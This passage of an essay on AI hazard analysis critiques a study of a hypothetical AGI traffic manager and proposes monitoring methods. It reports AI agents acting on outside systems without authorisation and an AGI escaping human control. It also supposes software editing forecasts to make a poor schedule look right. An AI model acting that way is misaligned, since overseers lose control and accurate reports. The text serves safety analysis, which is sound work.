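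The researchers also built some of their conclusions into the model. The 41 pieces of information in their network include "Threats from AGI", "AGI plans" and "AGI awareness". They built the networks partly from the literature on AGI risk, including their own review, which already listed escape from human control as a leading concern. Escape from human control then appeared among the results when they broke the links.

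An analysis can reasonably start from known fears, as STPA does when it starts from a list of losses. But if the analyst builds a concern into the model, finding it in the results doesn't confirm it. The analyst learns something only if the model shows a new way the harm could happen, for example by identifying a report the controllers would need and who fails to send it.

To help separate the two, an analyst could replace MILTON with a department of human traffic managers and go through the 363 risks again. If crash data never reached the state government, road policy would suffer whether people or an AI managed traffic, so that risk does not depend on AI. The risks that disappear would be specific to AI, and the analyst could then check whether each one follows from a broken link or from what the researchers already believed about AGI.

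McLean and colleagues respond to the objection that no outsider validated the study by saying that members of the team developed the method, and that there are no experts on a system nobody is known to be building.

Dekker and Woods could have given that last reply too, since nobody had worked under free flight. Instead, they recruited people who did the nearest existing job and taught them the new rules. A road study could do the same with police officers, ambulance dispatchers and traffic control centre staff. It could teach them MILTON's rules, simulate a motorway pile-up, and withhold the crash reports to see how the participants respond.

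The case for doing the analysis early is stronger. McLean and colleagues point out that road transport has been slow to respond to the risks of new technology, such as mobile phones. Dekker and Woods, like Fleming and Leveson, argue that a system becomes harder to change as development proceeds. These arguments don't make the predictions more accurate, but a road authority can act on an early finding without believing the whole forecast. For instance, a second source of crash data would be worth having even if MILTON is never built.

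### The connection the study left out

McLean and colleagues leave the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet out of their analysis, though they mention cyberattacks and the possibility of an AGI with unrestricted access using what it found for harmful purposes.

In 2026, more than 20 years before MILTON's imagined launch, several AI developers reported that their agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation. These reports concern the subject that the MILTON researchers postponed, but they neither confirm nor refute anything in the study because the agents were not managing roads.

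Even if the researchers had included the internet, breaking links might not have revealed this kind of behaviour. EAST-BL only removes existing links, but an agent that acts on a system it was never meant to touch creates a new one. STPA has a related weakness. The town's analysis examined three commands, which would cover everything a controller limited to those three could issue. An agent that can operate general-purpose software has no fixed list of commands, so the analysis may omit the most dangerous one.

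An analyst could add a step to examine the links that should not exist. The five-task waterworks has 20 possible links and 8 real ones, which leaves 12 to consider. One of these would run from pump scheduling back to demand forecasting. If the scheduling software could edit the forecasts, it could make a poor schedule look right.

She could then add a single node for everything outside the plant. Each of the five tasks would have one possible link to it and one from it, which adds 10 questions for a total of 22. The new questions would include what happens if the dosing controller contacts an outside computer and what happens if an outside computer sends it instructions. MILTON's social network has 33 actors and a published total of 546 links, so the same exercise would mean asking about 510 missing links between actors and 66 to or from the outside. That is tedious but feasible, and many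 of the questions would take seconds to answer.

From this step, the company would learn which forbidden connections to block and where to look for attempts to make them, though it could not predict which one an agent might make.

### Checking early analyses against later records

The best evidence that hazard analysis can predict hazards would be an analysis completed before a system existed, followed by years of records from that system. Neither the road study nor the air traffic study offers this, because MILTON does not exist and Dekker and Woods wrote about free flight while it was still a proposal.

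Some planned systems never enter service, so predictions about how their operators would behave cannot be checked. Miller and Feigh cite an automated air traffic control project that took 14 years, cost five billion dollars and never entered service. They blame the failure on designers who concentrated on technology without adequately defining the future work. This supports doing the analysis early, but it doesn't show whether the analysis would have been accurate.

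A good analysis can also be hard to confirm, because if designers act on a warning, the accident doesn't happen and the warning looks mistaken. Dekker and Woods describe the same difficulty for air traffic controllers, who cannot learn whether an early intervention was necessary because, once they intervene, the problem doesn't occur either way.

Suppose an analyst gives ten warnings, the designers deal with six, and three of the four they ignore come true. She scores 30% if all ten warnings count, but 75% if only the ignored ones do. The higher figure is fairer but still not quite fair, because designers don't choose at random which warnings to ignore. Anyone planning to score warnings this way should record the warnings, the design changes and the reasons before the system starts running.

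The closest thing to a historical comparison in this literature is a 1976 report, cited by Dekker and Woods, on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors there could see little of what the automation was doing and didn't know whether stepping in would interfere with its own corrections, so they often let faults grow. More than 20 years later, the controllers in the free-flight study hesitated for similar reasons.

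As a forecast for air traffic control, the steel report would have correctly predicted the general pattern, that distant supervisors struggle to decide when to intervene. It would have missed the details that made the aircraft problem so hard, such as the danger of mixing controlled and uncontrolled aircraft. The match is also somewhat weaker evidence because Dekker and Woods knew about the steel plants before they designed their study. Still, it suggests that analysts may be better at anticipating kinds of trouble than particular events.

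*Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* argues that risk analysis and technology assessment have failed to predict the effects of technological choices, and that decision-makers should give up on prediction and study several alternative futures instead. For example, a road authority could describe three versions of MILTON: one that only advises, one that runs the roads while people still drive, and one that runs them after human driving has ended. It could then focus now on hazards that appear in all three versions, and leave those that appear only in the third until someone proposes a ban on human driving.

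The same work discusses "mere possibility arguments", which rest only on the fact that an action might have some consequence. It assesses them by first looking for possibilities that point in different directions. "MILTON might decide to abolish the roads" is one such argument against building MILTON. But refusing to build it might result in deaths it could have prevented, since about 1.35 million people die on the roads worldwide each year, according to the World Health Organization figure that McLean and colleagues cite. Neither possibility is enough to decide the question, so the authority needs evidence about how likely each one is, or a way to test MILTON on a small scale first.

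### Repeating the analysis while the system runs

Engineering X, a programme of the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering, considers established risk management methods generally effective but points out that they depend on people being able to see or imagine the uncertainties. If nobody imagines a hazard, following the same procedure more carefully may not help.

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues against relying on STPA alone because the method assumes that engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. In his view, this assumption no longer holds when AI components change their behaviour, working conditions shift, and people in different places interpret the situation differently. He considers surprise during operation inherent to such systems, and wants the systems to check continuously whether their designers' assumptions are still true.

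One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire incident at Kandahar in 2001. A GPS unit reset when its battery was changed, and then displayed its own coordinates instead of the target's. This is a poor example of an unavoidable surprise, because a designer could have found the problem by asking what the unit displays after losing power. Harel's argument is stronger for learned controllers, because an analyst cannot inspect a policy that the supplier has not yet trained.

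Harel proposes that engineers define a limited number of operating scenarios and that the system check whether all its parts are working to the same one. If it could not tell which scenario applied, it would switch to a safe mode that allowed only conservative actions. On the town's grid, however, no action is conservative in every state, since even doing nothing during an overload lets a line trip. Someone still has to work out beforehand which actions are safe in which states, so checking during operation can supplement the early analysis but not replace it. Harel acknowledges that his extension makes the analysis considerably more complex, and that mechanisms for coping with surprises can create new interactions.

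Carlucci and colleagues use a simpler method and reach a similar recommendation, that developers keep checking whether controls still work. One of the hazards they identify is that safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the AI model in use. The corresponding constraint requires safeguards to keep up with the model "at all times", which no analysis completed before launch can guarantee.

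A grid company could start by listing the assumptions behind its STPA. Each assumption needs something to monitor and a condition for reopening the analysis.

| Assumption about the town | What to monitor | When to reopen the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The generators change output by 5 MW a minute | The measured rate at every change | The rate drops below 5 MW a minute |
| The operator can properly check a proposal within three minutes | Approval times, and planted faults caught in training | She takes longer or misses planted faults |
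| Crews work only on lines that are out of service | Near-miss reports from crews | One crew goes to a live line |
| The AI controller can issue only its three commands | Network connections and rejected commands | It attempts anything else |
| The policy is the version that the company tested | The supplier's update record | Every update |

An operator might not notice on an ordinary evening that the generators had slowed slightly, but the company would find it in the log.

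Reopening the analysis need not mean starting again. A slower generator affects the timing constraints but not the rule about hospitals, so the analyst can revise only the entries that depend on the changed assumption, provided she recorded those connections the first time. For the town, even rechecking the whole reduced context table would take perhaps another afternoon. A system the size of MILTON would need a more selective approach.

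The company also needs a way for staff to report events that puzzled them, including harmless ones, because monitoring written assumptions will not reveal those that nobody wrote down. An operator might report that the controller has started opening the same line every Tuesday. There may be a good reason, such as a factory's weekly schedule, but if nobody can explain it, the analyst has found an assumption to add to the list.
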